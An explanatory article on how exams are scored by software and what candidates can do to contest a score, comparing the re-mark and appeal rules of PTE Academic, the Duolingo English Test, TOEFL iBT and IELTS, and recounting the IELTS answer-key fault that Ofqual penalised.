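# Contesting exam scores given by automated systems

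## How exams are scored by machine and what it means to contest a score

Automated scoring is the use of computers to mark exam answers, by any method from matching an answer key to prompting a language model. Computers have long marked multiple-choice papers, and many exam providers now also use them to mark constructed responses, which candidates write or speak instead of choosing from a list. The scores help decide university admission, visas, graduation and entry to professions, and some are wrong. A candidate who suspects an error has to find out how the mark was produced, who can review it and whether anyone has the power to change it. The answers depend on the software, what people do in the scoring process, and what the provider means by an appeal.

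Computer scoring of essays goes back to the 1960s, when Ellis Page, an American educational psychologist, built a program that predicted teachers' marks from countable properties of a text, such as its length. In 1999 the Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large US test provider, began using its e-rater engine on a business-school admission test, and automated essay scoring later became routine in the Graduate Record Examination and in TOEFL, a test of English. The scoring of short factual answers developed in parallel as a separate field, because the software has to recognise correct content and can ignore style. Programmers from outside the testing industry began working on automated scoring through public contests on the website Kaggle. *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa* (Vaughn and Justice, 2015) mentions two of these contests, one for essays and one for short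 answers. Later systems used neural networks and then large language models.

### Four kinds of scoring engine

A scoring engine is the software that produces the marks. In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper published in January 2026 by Ofqual, England's exams regulator, Williamson describes five ways to turn a candidate's text into a mark. Two of them train a neural network on answers that humans have marked, and counting those two as one leaves four.

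The simplest engine compares each answer with a key. Examiners decide what earns the mark, a programmer turns their decisions into rules, and the computer applies the rules. In Williamson's example the right answer is "oxygen". The examiners must decide before marking starts which misspellings to accept and whether the chemical symbol will do. When such an engine gives a wrong mark, the likely cause is a faulty key or a good answer that nobody foresaw.

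A feature-based engine bases its scores on how people marked earlier answers. Trained markers first score a sample of answers against a rubric, the written criteria for awarding points. Software then turns every answer into numbers called features, which include its length, a measure of its vocabulary, and perhaps a thousand or more others. A statistical procedure finds the weights on those features that best reproduce the human marks, and the engine applies the same weights to each new answer. The designers choose the features, and they may be tempted to include length because it may bring the engine's marks closer to the human ones, even though an essay test isn't meant to measure it. The statistical procedure may also give a trivial quality of writing more weight than an important one if the software measures the trivial one well and the important one badly.

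Neural networks do not need hand-picked features. Developers feed the network the text of marked answers, compare its output with the human marks, and adjust its internal numbers, often many millions of them, to reduce the difference. Some build the network from scratch. Others start with a language model such as Google's BERT, a network already trained on vast amounts of text to predict words, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on marked answers.

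A general-purpose language model can be prompted to score answers without being trained on marked ones. A developer gives the model the rubric and the candidate's answer, perhaps with a few marked examples, and asks for a mark. This approach is attractive mainly because it saves money. Engines that learn from human marks tend to work best with a set of marked answers to the same question, and many exams, including the main school exams in England, seldom reuse questions.

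All of these engines need digital text, so another program has to transcribe handwritten answers first. Williamson notes that transcription programs built on language models sometimes "correct" a candidate's mistakes or replace an unusual word with a common one. The engine then marks the altered text instead of what the candidate wrote.

Williamson compares the trained and prompted engines on several properties, and three of them matter directly in a dispute. The row for answer keys follows from how key matching works.

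| Engine | Can an expert explain the mark? | Same answer, same mark? | Where bias can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Yes | Yes | The list of accepted answers |
| Feature-based model | Yes | Yes | Human marks used in training |
| Neural network trained from scratch | No | Yes | Human marks used in training |
| Language model fine-tuned on marked answers | No | Not necessarily | Human marks, and the text of the original training |
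| Prompted general language model | No | Not necessarily | The text of the original training |

A "yes" under explanation means that an expert with full access could trace how the mark was produced. Candidates rarely have that access, and companies are often unwilling to disclose the details of their engines. For neural networks, researchers have built separate programs that estimate which words affected the mark, but these estimates can mislead. A prompted model will write a fluent justification on request, but it may not reflect the computation that produced the mark. The risk of being misled is greater here because the text looks so much like a marker's comment. Williamson cites research on GPT-4, an OpenAI model, warning that such a justification may make a mark seem sound when it actually rests on some biasing feature of the answer.

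A language model's output is usually partly random, and it can differ between runs even at the setting meant to remove the randomness. The companies that own the models also update them, sometimes without notice, so an answer submitted in June may be scored by a different version than one submitted in May.

But an engine that always gives the same answer the same mark will also repeat its mistakes. Williamson reproduces a 2013 statement that replacing human markers with a feature-based engine exchanges random error for systematic error. Human markers who misjudge essays tend to do so in different directions, while an engine that undervalues a certain style does so for everyone who writes that way.

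### Sole marker, partner or check

Providers use the same scoring engine in different roles. When it is the sole marker, its mark stands without any other marker's judgement. Ofqual's rules do not permit this for the qualifications it regulates, but other testing programmes work under different rules. Hybrid scoring is any process that uses both machine and human marks, in whatever proportion.

In one hybrid arrangement, the engine and a person each mark every answer. The provider may average the two marks, add them, or put the human mark into a formula with the engine's features. If the two marks differ by more than a set amount, the answer may go to a second person.

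In another arrangement, the engine marks everything and people re-mark a sample, or only the answers that the software flags as unusual. Williamson asks whether, when a sample turns up a wrong mark, humans must re-mark every answer or only those with the same problem. Limiting the re-marking saves money, but some candidates are then marked to a slightly different standard.

The engine may also be used only to check human marking. People award the marks, the engine scores the same answers separately, and a large discrepancy leads to a second human marking or further training for the marker. Markers don't see the engine's score, which avoids anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen. Anchoring is a serious weakness when people only review marks the engine has already given, and reviewing every mark also uses up the savings that were the reason for using the engine.

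Testing specialists agree that a scoring engine needs stronger evidence behind it when it is the only marker than when it serves as a check. The phrase "human in the loop" does little to distinguish these roles. Legal scholarship that Williamson draws on treats the machine as the decision-maker whenever a person approves its output without review. It is useful for a candidate to know whether anyone read the answer before the result was released, and whether that reading could have changed the mark.

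### Measuring agreement with human markers

Developers usually judge an engine by how closely its marks track those of human markers. The commonest measure in the studies collected by *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), a research synthesis, is quadratic weighted kappa. It discounts the agreement that chance would produce and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. *Empirical Comparison of Encoder-Based Language Models and Feature-Based Supervised Machine Learning Approaches* (2026) gives the standard formula, for a scale with *N* possible marks:

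$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{chance}}}, \qquad \text{weight} = \left(\frac{h-e}{N-1}\right)^2$$

Each *D* measures disagreement across every possible pair of marks, *h* from the human and *e* from the engine. It is the sum, over all pairs, of the number of answers with that pair times a weight. The weight is zero when the marks match and grows with the square of the gap between them. The top of the fraction uses the actual numbers of answers, and the bottom uses the numbers expected if the two sets of marks were unrelated. The expected number for a pair is the number of answers the human marked *h*, times the number the engine marked *e*, divided by the total number of answers.

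Suppose a human and an engine each mark 20 essays on a scale from 1 to 3, with these invented results:

| | Engine gives 1 | Engine gives 2 | Engine gives 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human gives 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Human gives 2 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 10 |
| Human gives 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 5 | 10 | 5 | 20 |

They agree on 16 essays and differ by one mark on the other four. On a three-point scale, a one-mark gap has weight 1/4 and a two-mark gap has weight 1, so the top of the fraction is 4 × 1/4 = 1. The bottom uses the counts expected by chance, which are 5 × 10 / 20 = 2.5 essays in each of the four cells one mark apart and 5 × 5 / 20 = 1.25 in each of the two corner cells. These total 10 and 2.5 essays, so the bottom is 10 × 1/4 + 2.5 × 1 = 5. Kappa is therefore 1 − 1/5 = 0.80.

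The scores on the four disputed essays could instead be two marks apart, with the engine giving a 3 to two essays that the human gave a 1, and a 1 to two that the human gave a 3. The totals would stay the same, and the engine and the human would still agree on 16 of the 20 essays. But the top of the fraction would rise to 4, and kappa would drop to 0.20. Perfect agreement would give a kappa of 1, and chance-level agreement would give 0.

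Kappa describes a batch of answers and does not identify the candidates whose marks differed. In the first version of the example, kappa is 0.80 even though the engine and the human gave different marks to one candidate in five. Kappa takes the human mark as the reference, although human markers disagree with one another. Agreement can also be high when the engine's marks and the human's depend on different features of the text. Kappa is therefore only part of the case for an engine's validity, the degree to which evidence supports reading its scores as a measure of the intended ability. Testing specialists call that ability the construct.

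### Measurement error and the cut score

A candidate's score would vary from test to test even with perfect marking, because the questions differ and people have good and bad days. The standard error of measurement is the typical distance between a candidate's reported score and the average they would get over many equivalent tests. It matters most near a cut score, the lowest score that passes or meets an institution's requirement.

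IELTS, an English test with a nine-band scale, publishes figures that allow a worked example. Human examiners rate its Writing and Speaking sections, but the arithmetic is the same whoever or whatever does the marking. The formula is

$$\text{SEM} = \text{SD} \times \sqrt{1 - r}$$

where SD is the standard deviation of candidates' scores and *r* is the reliability, an index of consistency that runs up to 1. For Listening in 2024–25 the standard deviation was 1.36 bands and the average reliability 0.90, which gives a standard error of 0.43 of a band. Academic Reading comes out at 0.36. For the overall Academic score, which pools four sections, the figure is much smaller, 0.17.

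Take a candidate whose long-run average lies exactly on the pass line. Chance pushes the score down about as often as up, so this person fails about half the time, however small the standard error is. Rounding gives some protection in practice. The overall band at IELTS is the average of the four section bands rounded to the nearest half band, and an average of 6.25 goes up to 6.5. A university that asks for 6.5 has in effect drawn its line at 6.25. A candidate with a long-run average of 6.5 therefore has a cushion of 0.25, or about one and a half standard errors, and if errors follow a bell curve will miss the requirement roughly 7% of the time. (Averages move in steps of an eighth of a band. Allowing for that brings the figure nearer 3%.)

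Requirements for single sections are easier to miss by chance. If the university also requires 6.5 in Listening, the same cushion is only 0.6 of a standard error, and a candidate whose true score is 6.5 will score below that about 28% of the time. For Academic Reading, the figure is about 24%. A candidate exactly at the requirement in both sections will miss at least one about 46% of the time, assuming that half-bands are rounded in the ordinary way and that errors in the two sections are independent.

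All of these cases can happen without anyone making a mistake. Marking the same Listening answers again would mostly confirm the result, because much of the error comes from which questions happened to be on the test. Marking errors add to this, and near a boundary even a small one can change the overall result. In one of IELTS's own examples, a candidate scores 6.5, 6.5, 5.5 and 6.0, an average of 6.125, which IELTS reports as 6.0. Another half band in Writing would raise the average to 6.25 and the overall result to 6.5.

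### What "appeal" can mean

A candidate who wants to appeal may be asking for any of six things, and they differ in whether they can change the score.

| Form of challenge | What happens | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The provider gives reasons for the mark | None in itself |
| Access to the script | The candidate sees the answers, perhaps with the marks on them | None in itself |
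| Rescore | A person or an engine marks the same answers afresh | Can change it |
| Procedural appeal | A reviewer checks whether the provider followed its own rules | None directly, though it may lead to a rescore |
| Retake | The candidate sits a new test | Produces a new score and leaves the old one uncorrected |
| Complaint to a regulator | An outside body examines the provider's conduct | Depends on the regulator's powers |

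In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, the philosophers Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish recourse, which helps a person get a better decision next time, from contesting, which aims to undo a decision already made. A retake is a form of recourse. It assumes the first score was correct and puts the burden of improving it on the candidate, which is reasonable after a bad day but unfair after a marking error. Huang and Grote separate both from justification, the case for using a model on a whole population. Agreement statistics such as kappa belong to justification. A provider that answers an individual complaint with them defends the engine in general but doesn't address whether that candidate's score was right.

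In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) distinguish the evidence that should trigger a review from the stronger evidence that should overturn a decision. They argue that the usual computer-generated explanations fall short of the stronger standard. For example, a candidate might learn that the same essay would have passed with one more paragraph. That may suggest that the scoring engine overvalues length and scores some similar essays wrongly, but it does not establish that this essay deserved to pass.

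Freiesleben and colleagues think three kinds of evidence can better support a challenge. The first is disagreement among equally good models. If ten engines with the same track record split seven to three on whether an essay passes, at least three of them are wrong, whichever verdict is correct, and the provider's choice of engine decided the outcome. Candidates can seldom gather this evidence alone, because they would need access to the rival engines or a provider willing to run them. The second is wrong input, which in an exam could be a misread word or a missing page. The third is evidence that the model never took into account. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a student accused of cheating who produces drafts and a version history. Such evidence is less useful in a dispute over marks, since an exam normally credits only what the candidate wrote on the day.

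### What contestability requires

A provider can formally offer several of these routes even though the candidate can't use any of them. Contestability is an affected person's practical ability to learn the basis of a decision, challenge it and have it corrected. Huang and Grote use the word more narrowly, for the information a person needs to demand that a decision be revoked. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, hold that contestability also requires a channel for the challenge and a process for reviewing it. The broader sense fits exams better, because a candidate may have excellent grounds for a challenge and find that nobody is obliged to consider them.

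Lyons and colleagues report that people have been stopped from challenging automated decisions by US state governments because they weren't told a decision had been made, got poor explanations, or had too little information about how to appeal. Others don't go to court because they lack the money or time, or don't know their rights. Most of this carries over to exams. Candidates who don't know that a machine marked their exam have no reason to ask about its known weaknesses, and a successful rescore does little good if it comes after the university has filled its places.

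*Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, a 2026 legal paper, argues that an appeal is only for show unless it has an impartial reviewer with guaranteed access to the record, short published deadlines, reasons tied to the published rules, and a remedy that repairs the harm.

Whether a rescore reconsiders the answer depends partly on the kind of engine. A feature-based engine that processes the same answer again will return the same mark, even if that mark was wrong. A prompted language model may return a different mark even though nobody has found a mistake. A person who marks the answer afresh, without seeing the first mark, reconsiders the judgement. Even then, if the fault lies in the answer key or the weights, correcting one script is not enough, because the same fault will have lowered the marks of other candidates who never complained.

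## What test providers' published rules let candidates challenge

A candidate who thinks a score is wrong has to start with the provider's rules, which are usually part of the agreement for taking the test. ETS, for example, describes its rules as a legally binding contract in its *2026-2027 TOEFL iBT Information Bulletin* (2026) and reserves the right to change them without notice. Such rules determine whether anyone will mark the answers again, which answers that covers, how soon the candidate must ask, what it costs and whether the score can go down. Four English tests that many universities accept differ on most of these points: Pearson's PTE Academic, the Duolingo English Test, ETS's TOEFL iBT, and IELTS.

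### Who or what marks the four English tests

According to Pearson's *PTE changes 2025*, every answer on PTE Academic gets a machine score, and in seven of the 22 question types a person marks the content as well. These include the essay, the spoken description of an image and the summary of a group discussion. The human markers see only the answer, never the candidate's name or photograph, and several of them are likely to share one candidate's test. If the human and machine marks differ, a second person decides. Pearson says people never mark pronunciation or oral fluency, and presents this as a protection for candidates because no human marker will judge their accent.

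Duolingo uses no human markers. Its *Scoring Guide for Teachers, 2026* attributes all scoring to AI, but this includes two methods. Duolingo explains elsewhere that fixed rules score the reading and listening answers. These rules mark an answer right or wrong, or give partial credit, for example when a candidate makes a small slip in typing out a spoken sentence. Two trained models score speaking and writing by measuring features of the answer and combining them into a score that imitates human marks. Proctors review every spoken answer, but only to check that the candidate made a genuine effort. They also review answers that the software flags as off topic or gibberish.

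ETS redesigned TOEFL in January 2026. It marks Reading, Listening and a sentence-building task in Writing against an answer key, and uses an automated engine to score the other Writing tasks and all of Speaking. *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT Enhancements* (ETS, 2026) says that the engine does the scoring, while human markers supply its training data and oversee it. *TOEFL iBT Technical Manual* (Manna et al., 2025) adds that people score answers for which the engine's confidence is low, and regularly review a random sample of the rest. It also says that more than one rater scores each candidate's responses, but doesn't make clear whether the engine counts as a rater. A candidate can't tell from these accounts whether a person marked a particular essay.

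IELTS is the useful comparison, because human examiners mark its Writing and Speaking sections.

### The terms side by side

The PTE terms in the table come from Pearson's *Requesting a PTE Rescore or Technical Review*. The TOEFL terms come from the bulletin and ETS's *TOEFL iBT Test Registration Fee*, and the IELTS terms mainly from British Council's *Request an IELTS re-mark*. IELTS fees vary by test centre. The University of Manchester's *What to do next* lists £150, and IELTS's *Didn’t get the results you need?* lists A$240 for any number of sections in Australia. The Duolingo column covers appeals against a refusal to certify a result, because Duolingo's rules provide for no other kind. Its time limits come from Arno's *What To Do If Your Duolingo English Test Was Not Certified*, a guide by a test-preparation firm.

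| | PTE Academic | Duolingo English Test | TOEFL iBT | IELTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the candidate can challenge | The whole test, as one unit | Some refusals to certify a result | Speaking, Writing or both | Any section or all of them |
| Deadline | 14 days after the score comes out | 72 hours after the refusal | 30 days after the test | Six weeks after the test |
| Fee | US$160 | None listed | US$80 per section | Varies, e.g. £150 or A$240 |
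| Refund | If the overall score or a skill score changes | Does not apply | None promised | If a section score rises |
| Reviewer | A human expert | An appeals specialist | "Scoring specialists" | A senior examiner who doesn't know the first score |
| Can the score fall? | Yes | Does not apply | Yes | Not on a re-mark |
| Time to an answer | None given | Four business days | Three weeks if the score stands | Up to 21 days |
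| Reasons for the mark | None promised | Reason for the refusal only | None promised | None promised |

The last row is the most uniform. A TOEFL candidate whose score stands gets an email confirming it, and a PTE or IELTS candidate whose score changes gets a new report, but no provider promises in its rules to explain why an answer earned its mark. Providers do explain how they mark in general. Pearson and ETS publish their scoring criteria, and Duolingo's guide for teachers includes 18 real answers, each with its score and a short commentary.

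Duolingo sends universities a sample of the candidate's writing and speech along with the score, and ETS lets institutions read and listen to TOEFL answers through its verification service. An admissions officer who doubts a score can therefore look at the candidate's own work, although only the provider can change the score.

For faults in an answer key, the most important rule is which sections a candidate can have reviewed. ETS's *Understanding TOEFL Scores* states that candidates cannot have Reading and Listening scores reviewed or appeal against them, so a candidate who suspects a faulty key has no way to challenge it. IELTS will re-mark Listening and Reading on request, and a PTE rescore covers every skill.

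### What a PTE rescore covers

PTE is the clearest case of a human reviewing a machine's score. The candidate phones Pearson and pays US$160, and a human expert marks the entire test again. The new score immediately replaces the old one, whether it is higher or lower, and the old report is no longer available. A candidate who has already sent the score to a university must report the change. Pearson refunds the fee if the score changes in either direction.

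A candidate can't limit the rescore to the skill in dispute. Suppose a university requires 65 in every skill, and a candidate has 63 in Speaking and 65 in Writing. The rescore could raise Speaking to the required score but lower Writing below it. With TOEFL or IELTS, the same candidate could ask for a review of Speaking alone.

Pearson also restricts when a candidate may request a rescore. It allows one per registration, for the most recent test only, and refuses the request if the candidate has already booked another test. This last condition forces a choice between contesting the score and retaking the test, although a candidate with an application deadline would sensibly start both at once in case the rescore fails.

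It is unclear whether a human expert scores pronunciation and fluency in a rescore. Pearson tells candidates who ask for a rescore that a person will mark the entire test, but in explaining the 2025 changes, it says that a human expert will never score those two traits. These statements can both be true only if the second is about ordinary marking.

If Pearson means that people re-mark pronunciation and fluency in a rescore, candidates get a second opinion on the two traits that normally only the engine marks. They also face the human judgement of accent that Pearson says its system avoids, and people will have marked their pronunciation when only the engine has marked everyone else's. If people don't re-mark these traits, the engine's marks stand, and candidates who believe the software misjudged their accent would be paying for a review that could not address their complaint.

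The first reading fits the rescore page better, because Pearson contrasts a machine-scored test with a rescore by a human there. But Pearson doesn't address the conflict on either page, so a candidate with a complaint about pronunciation has good reason to ask before paying. It is also unclear whether the expert sees the original score. The British Council states that its examiner does not, which guards against the first mark influencing the second. Pearson says that the people who mark content in ordinary scoring see only the answer, but it doesn't say whether this is true of rescores. ETS doesn't say whether its scoring specialists see the original score.

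Candidates who suspect a bad recording can pay Pearson US$50 for a separate technical review of the Speaking audio. The review cannot change the score. If the reviewers find a fault, Pearson refunds the review fee and the test fee, or replaces the voucher that paid for the test, but the candidate has to sit the test again to get a reliable score. If they find no fault, Pearson does not refund the review fee.

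A technical review of the audio can take 15 business days, or three weeks, but the right to a rescore expires after 14 calendar days. A candidate who waits for the result of the review before deciding on a rescore may miss the deadline.

Pearson also opens a case under its malpractice policy if the staff handling a request for either service suspect malpractice. It can then revoke the score and ban the candidate from future tests.

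### Duolingo's appeals against a refusal to certify

Duolingo relies on automated scoring at least as heavily as Pearson but offers no human rescore. Its appeals concern certification instead. Before a result can go to a university, proctors check the test session, and Duolingo then decides whether to certify the result. Its misconduct rules divide refusals to certify into three categories.

Duolingo's mildest finding is a rule violation, which means that the test environment may not have been secure. The candidate cannot appeal, but may take the test again if the purchase includes another attempt. "Possible misconduct" means there is strong evidence that the candidate had help from a person or another source. The candidate loses any remaining attempts but may appeal. For "evident misconduct", Duolingo blocks the candidate permanently, but the candidate may still appeal. According to Arno,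 the candidate can appeal only once, and the specialist's decision is final.

Candidates can't appeal the mildest finding, but repeated findings can lead to a serious penalty. A pattern of rule violations on several tests within a year can bring a one-year suspension, during which the candidate can't take the test or send existing certified results to new institutions. Denying an appeal for the mildest finding would be reasonable if the candidate only had to retake the test.

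Duolingo's misconduct rules, account of scoring and guide for teachers describe no way to challenge a certified score, though Duolingo doesn't expressly forbid a challenge. A candidate who thinks the automated system scored an essay too low has no form to fill in or reviewer to ask for, so the practical option is to pay for another test.

Duolingo reports that, overall, its models agree with human markers about 85% of the time, roughly as often as two humans agree with each other, and that the models don't tire or vary as people do. The models and human markers therefore disagree about 15% of the time, though some of those disagreements will be the human's mistake. A candidate can't find out whether their answer was one of the disagreements, or get the human mark that would show this.

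### The cost and risk of asking

For TOEFL candidates, one condition on score reviews may matter more than the review fee. ETS refuses a review to anyone who has already asked it to send scores to an institution. The test fee includes reports to as many as four institutions, but candidates must name them before seeing any scores, by 10 p.m. on the day before the test according to the bulletin. Read literally, the rule means that a candidate who uses even one of these free reports gives up the right to a review.

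To keep the right to a review, a candidate has to leave the list of score recipients empty, wait for the scores, decide whether to request a review, and then buy the score reports separately. ETS's fee list gives a price of US$29 per report, so four cost US$116, more than the US$80 fee for reviewing one section. A review can take three weeks, which may be too long for an application deadline. Pearson advises candidates to request a rescore before sharing their score, but lets them request one afterwards.

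ETS makes a retake comparatively attractive. A candidate may retake TOEFL after three days, any number of times, and each report also shows the best result in each section over the past two years. If a university accepts these combined scores, a retake can only help, while a review may lower the score. But a retake costs a full test fee and does not correct any marking error in the original result.

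IELTS removes the risk of a lower score, at least at the re-mark stage. This makes it much easier for candidates to challenge a mark, but it also means that some scores will rise by chance. Suppose, with invented figures, that two equally careful examiners differ by at least half a band on 30% of Writing papers, and that the second is as likely to be higher as lower. A re-mark would then raise the score of 15% of the candidates who asked for one, even if the first examiner had made no mistake. Another 15% would get a lower second mark, which IELTS would ignore. Candidates who can't afford the fee or don't know about the service are just as likely to get an unlucky low mark the first time, but they don't get a re-mark.

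When a re-mark can lower a score as well as raise it, as with PTE and TOEFL, candidates who request one don't gain an advantage from chance. But the risk of a lower score also discourages candidates with a good case, particularly those whose score already meets some of the requirements they face. It might be fairer to protect candidates from a lower score and make re-marks cheap or free, although the provider would then have to pay for many more re-marks.

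None of these rules includes figures on how many people request a re-mark or how many scores change, so it is hard for a candidate to judge whether a re-mark is worth US$160. Such figures would need careful interpretation, because an IELTS success rate would include increases due to luck, and people who pay for a re-mark are not typical of all test takers.

### Appeals that examine only the procedure

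After a rescore, a PTE candidate can appeal. Under Pearson's *PTE Appeals Policy*, an appeal covers whether the company followed its own procedures, applied them fairly and met regulatory requirements, but nobody looks at the answers again. The candidate must apply within 15 business days of the rescore result and pay US$120 within 48 hours of applying. A Pearson assessment expert with no earlier part in the case reviews it and upholds or dismisses the appeal within 30 business days.

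A candidate who loses may pay US$150 for a second stage, which has the same time limits. An independent reviewer then examines the steps that Pearson took in the first stage, and the reviewer's decision is final. Pearson refunds the fee at either stage if the appeal succeeds.

The whole route costs US$430 if every step fails. After the rescore result, the remaining steps can take another 90 business days, or about 18 weeks, if both sides use all the time allowed. Many university deadlines would have passed by then.

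A procedural appeal is badly suited to scoring engine errors. If someone lost a recording or mixed up two candidates' files, a reviewer could find that Pearson had broken its own rules. But if the engine scored a certain accent or style too low while everything ran as intended, the appeal would fail despite the wrong mark. Even when an appeal succeeds, the refund is the only consequence Pearson specifies in the policy.

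IELTS appeals also do not reassess the candidate's work. Cambridge English, which handles them, requires a re-mark first and accepts appeals within 21 days of the decision. At the first stage, an independent authority considers the papers. At the second, a committee considers the case, and the candidate may appear in person. At least one committee member has had no connection with the organisation for five years. Each stage can take ten weeks. An appeal can lower the candidate's score, unlike a re-mark.

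If an appeal shows that the procedures failed, Cambridge English may order new marking. If an appeal casts doubt on a result, it also commits to looking for other candidates with the same problem and, where possible, correcting or mitigating the error. Pearson's appeals policy contains no comparable commitment. A marking error of this kind gave some IELTS candidates incorrect results, and a spokesperson apologised for it in IELTS's *Ofqual enforcement action* (2026).

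Complaints about the day of the test follow a separate route. Under its guide for Australia, New Zealand, the Pacific and Japan, IELTS accepts complaints about the circumstances of the test but not about the results. If a complaint arrives before the results come out, the possible remedies include a new sitting, a refund and a re-mark by a senior examiner. After that, the guide lists only an explanation and correction of the error, though it allows for other remedies. A candidate with a faulty headset who waits for the score before complaining may therefore lose the most useful remedies.

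### Admissions and licensing exams

The GRE, which many US graduate schools use in admissions, comes from the same provider as TOEFL but gives human markers a larger role. *Everything You Need to Know about the GRE*, by the education company Shorelight, explains that a trained person and ETS's e-rater engine both score the essays. If the two scores are close, the result is their average, so half of any small error by the engine remains in the result. If they differ significantly, a second person marks the essay, and the result is the average of the two human scores. A large disagreement therefore removes the engine's score without the candidate having to do anything.

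GRE candidates can also request a review of their Analytical Writing score. ETS does not give refunds, according to its *GRE Score Review Request Form*, which is for people paying by cheque or money order. The GMAT, the GRE's business-school counterpart, dropped its essay in the edition that replaced the older exam in early 2024. Its remaining questions have fixed answers, so candidates can no longer dispute how an engine judged their writing.

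Computers have scored more than multiple-choice answers on professional licensing exams for years. Step 3 of the United States Medical Licensing Examination includes simulated cases in which candidates order tests and treatments for a patient, and software scores those decisions. Software also largely scored the writing tasks on the US exam for certified public accountants until a redesign removed them at the start of 2024.

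People still mark the written answers on the bar exam, which US states use to admit lawyers. The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) declared a new version ready for launch in May 2026. According to NCBE's *The NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026), software marks the standalone multiple-choice questions against a key, and these make up 49% of the score. The other 51% comes from sets of linked questions and longer tasks that imitate legal work. Two trained graders mark each written answer without seeing the candidate's name or each other's mark.

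The software sends an answer for reconciliation when the two marks are too far apart, not when a candidate asks. The graders may discuss the answer, or a team leader or senior adjudicator may decide. The system stores the original marks, the final mark, the graders' identities and the time of each action. This record would be very useful to a candidate contesting a mark, since it would show whether the graders disagreed and who settled the final mark, but NCBE keeps it for oversight and for defending the results. Each state or other jurisdiction appoints its own graders and decides whom to admit, so any right to a regrade depends on local rules.

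NCBE is studying whether AI could help score written answers. *AI and the Bar Exam* (Scheer, 2025) reports that NCBE had not used AI in operational scoring as of summer 2025. Scheer, who sits on NCBE's board, describes a strict "human-in-the-loop" policy under which experts in law and measurement would review, validate and control every process that AI assists. The policy may be weaker than it sounds, because experts could control a scoring process by testing the engine and checking samples, without anyone reading most candidates' answers.

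NCBE's promise of notice is more definite. It would tell the jurisdictions at least a year before using AI to help score any part of the exam that counts, and explain in detail what the AI would and would not do. This gives them time to object, or to write regrading rules before the first disputed score. Scheer also promises open communication with candidates, but the year's notice goes to the jurisdictions.

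## Scoring failures that were investigated

Test providers' review procedures begin when a candidate suspects a wrong score and asks for a review within a few weeks, but two recent failures of automated scoring were discovered in other ways. IELTS issued wrong Listening and Reading scores for two years before the exam body found the fault through its own monitoring. In Massachusetts, a teacher noticed odd marks on school essays that software had scored, and the state corrected them within weeks.

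### How IELTS marked correct answers wrong

Software marks the Listening and Reading sections of IELTS. The British Council, IDP and Cambridge University Press & Assessment jointly own the test (Camden, 2026, *Cambridge fined £875k for automated test blunder*). Cambridge English, the University of Cambridge's awarding body, is accountable to Ofqual for the test.

The details come mainly from Ofqual's *Notice of a Monetary Penalty in respect of Cambridge English* (2026). The test platform holds the questions and collects the answers. It sends each candidate's answers and the answer key to a separate marking program, which compares them and returns the marks. The platform then works out the results. Human experts set the marking rules, and the system uses no machine learning.

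The faults arose where data passed between the two programs. They affected four types of "Gap Match" question in the on-screen test. Candidates answer these questions by choosing words from a list to complete a sentence.

In the first fault, the marking program received the answer key in the wrong order. In an invented example, a sentence has two blanks, and the correct answers are "river" and then "bridge". If the key arrives as "bridge, river", a candidate who fills both blanks correctly gets no marks, while one who swaps the words gets full marks. Few candidates make the exact mistake that matches a scrambled key, so the fault mostly lowered the scores of people who knew the answers.

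The second fault concerned accents, umlauts and cedillas. IELTS doesn't test punctuation in these two sections, and its policy is to ignore such marks whether or not the candidate uses them properly. In certain circumstances the software didn't ignore them and gave a correct answer 0 instead of 1, so a candidate who typed "café" could lose the mark. People whose first language uses accents probably type them more often, so this fault may have affected some nationalities more than others, but Ofqual gives no breakdown by nationality.

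Ofqual's figures for the whole period are:

| | Number of tests |
|---|---|
| Taken between August 2023 and September 2025 | 7,786,614 |
| With a wrong mark | 93,865 |
| With a wrong section score or overall score | 63,216 |
| With a wrong overall score | 21,717 |
| Overall score too low | 20,602 |
| Overall score too high | 1,115 |

The 63,216 tests with a wrong result belonged to 62,794 people. Ofqual describes the 93,865 as wrongly marked responses in its press release, but the penalty notice describes them as tests, and one test could contain several wrong marks.

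About 1.2% of tests had a wrong mark and 0.8% had a wrong result. IELTS told the public that over 99% of tests "were unaffected", which is true only of results. Ofqual doesn't say whether the total of 7.8 million tests includes those taken on paper. If it does, the rates may have been higher among people who took the test on screen.

Only about a third of the wrong results changed the overall score. A half-band error in one section moves the four-section average by an eighth of a band, which changes the rounded result about one time in four. The actual share was higher, presumably because some section scores were wrong by more than half a band. Even when the overall score did not change, a wrong section score could do harm, since many universities and employers set a minimum for each section.

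Two corrections raised the overall score by a full band, and the rest changed it by half a band. In 2,740 tests, the correction moved the candidate to a different level of the Common European Framework of Reference, the language ability scale that many institutions use to state their requirements.

### Why the fault lasted two years

According to IELTS, the affected tests ran from 24 August 2023 to 4 September 2025. Cambridge English found the problem when it repaired part of its error monitoring, and told Ofqual on 8 September. An independent audit traced the causes to a modernisation of the computer systems that began in June 2019. Cambridge English accepted that it had made changes without adequate testing, documentation or staff, and had missed chances to prevent or limit the failure.

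The exam body had also had an earlier warning. Ofqual's *CAE Undertaking* (2020) describes an audit of the same body, then called Cambridge Assessment English, that found significant weaknesses in its controls. Ofqual's concerns included errors in marking keys and the release of incorrect results. The exam body promised improvements, and Ofqual closed the case as satisfied in December 2022, less than nine months before the new fault began.

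Average scores would not have exposed the fault. Even if every affected candidate had lost a full band in Reading, the average for all candidates would have fallen by only about 0.01 of a band. Checking each question separately is more likely to reveal this kind of fault. Strong candidates normally do better than weak ones on each question, and a scrambled answer key reverses this, so the question stands out even if few people have answered it. Exam bodies commonly run this kind of analysis, and Ofqual doesn't explain why no such check caught the fault.

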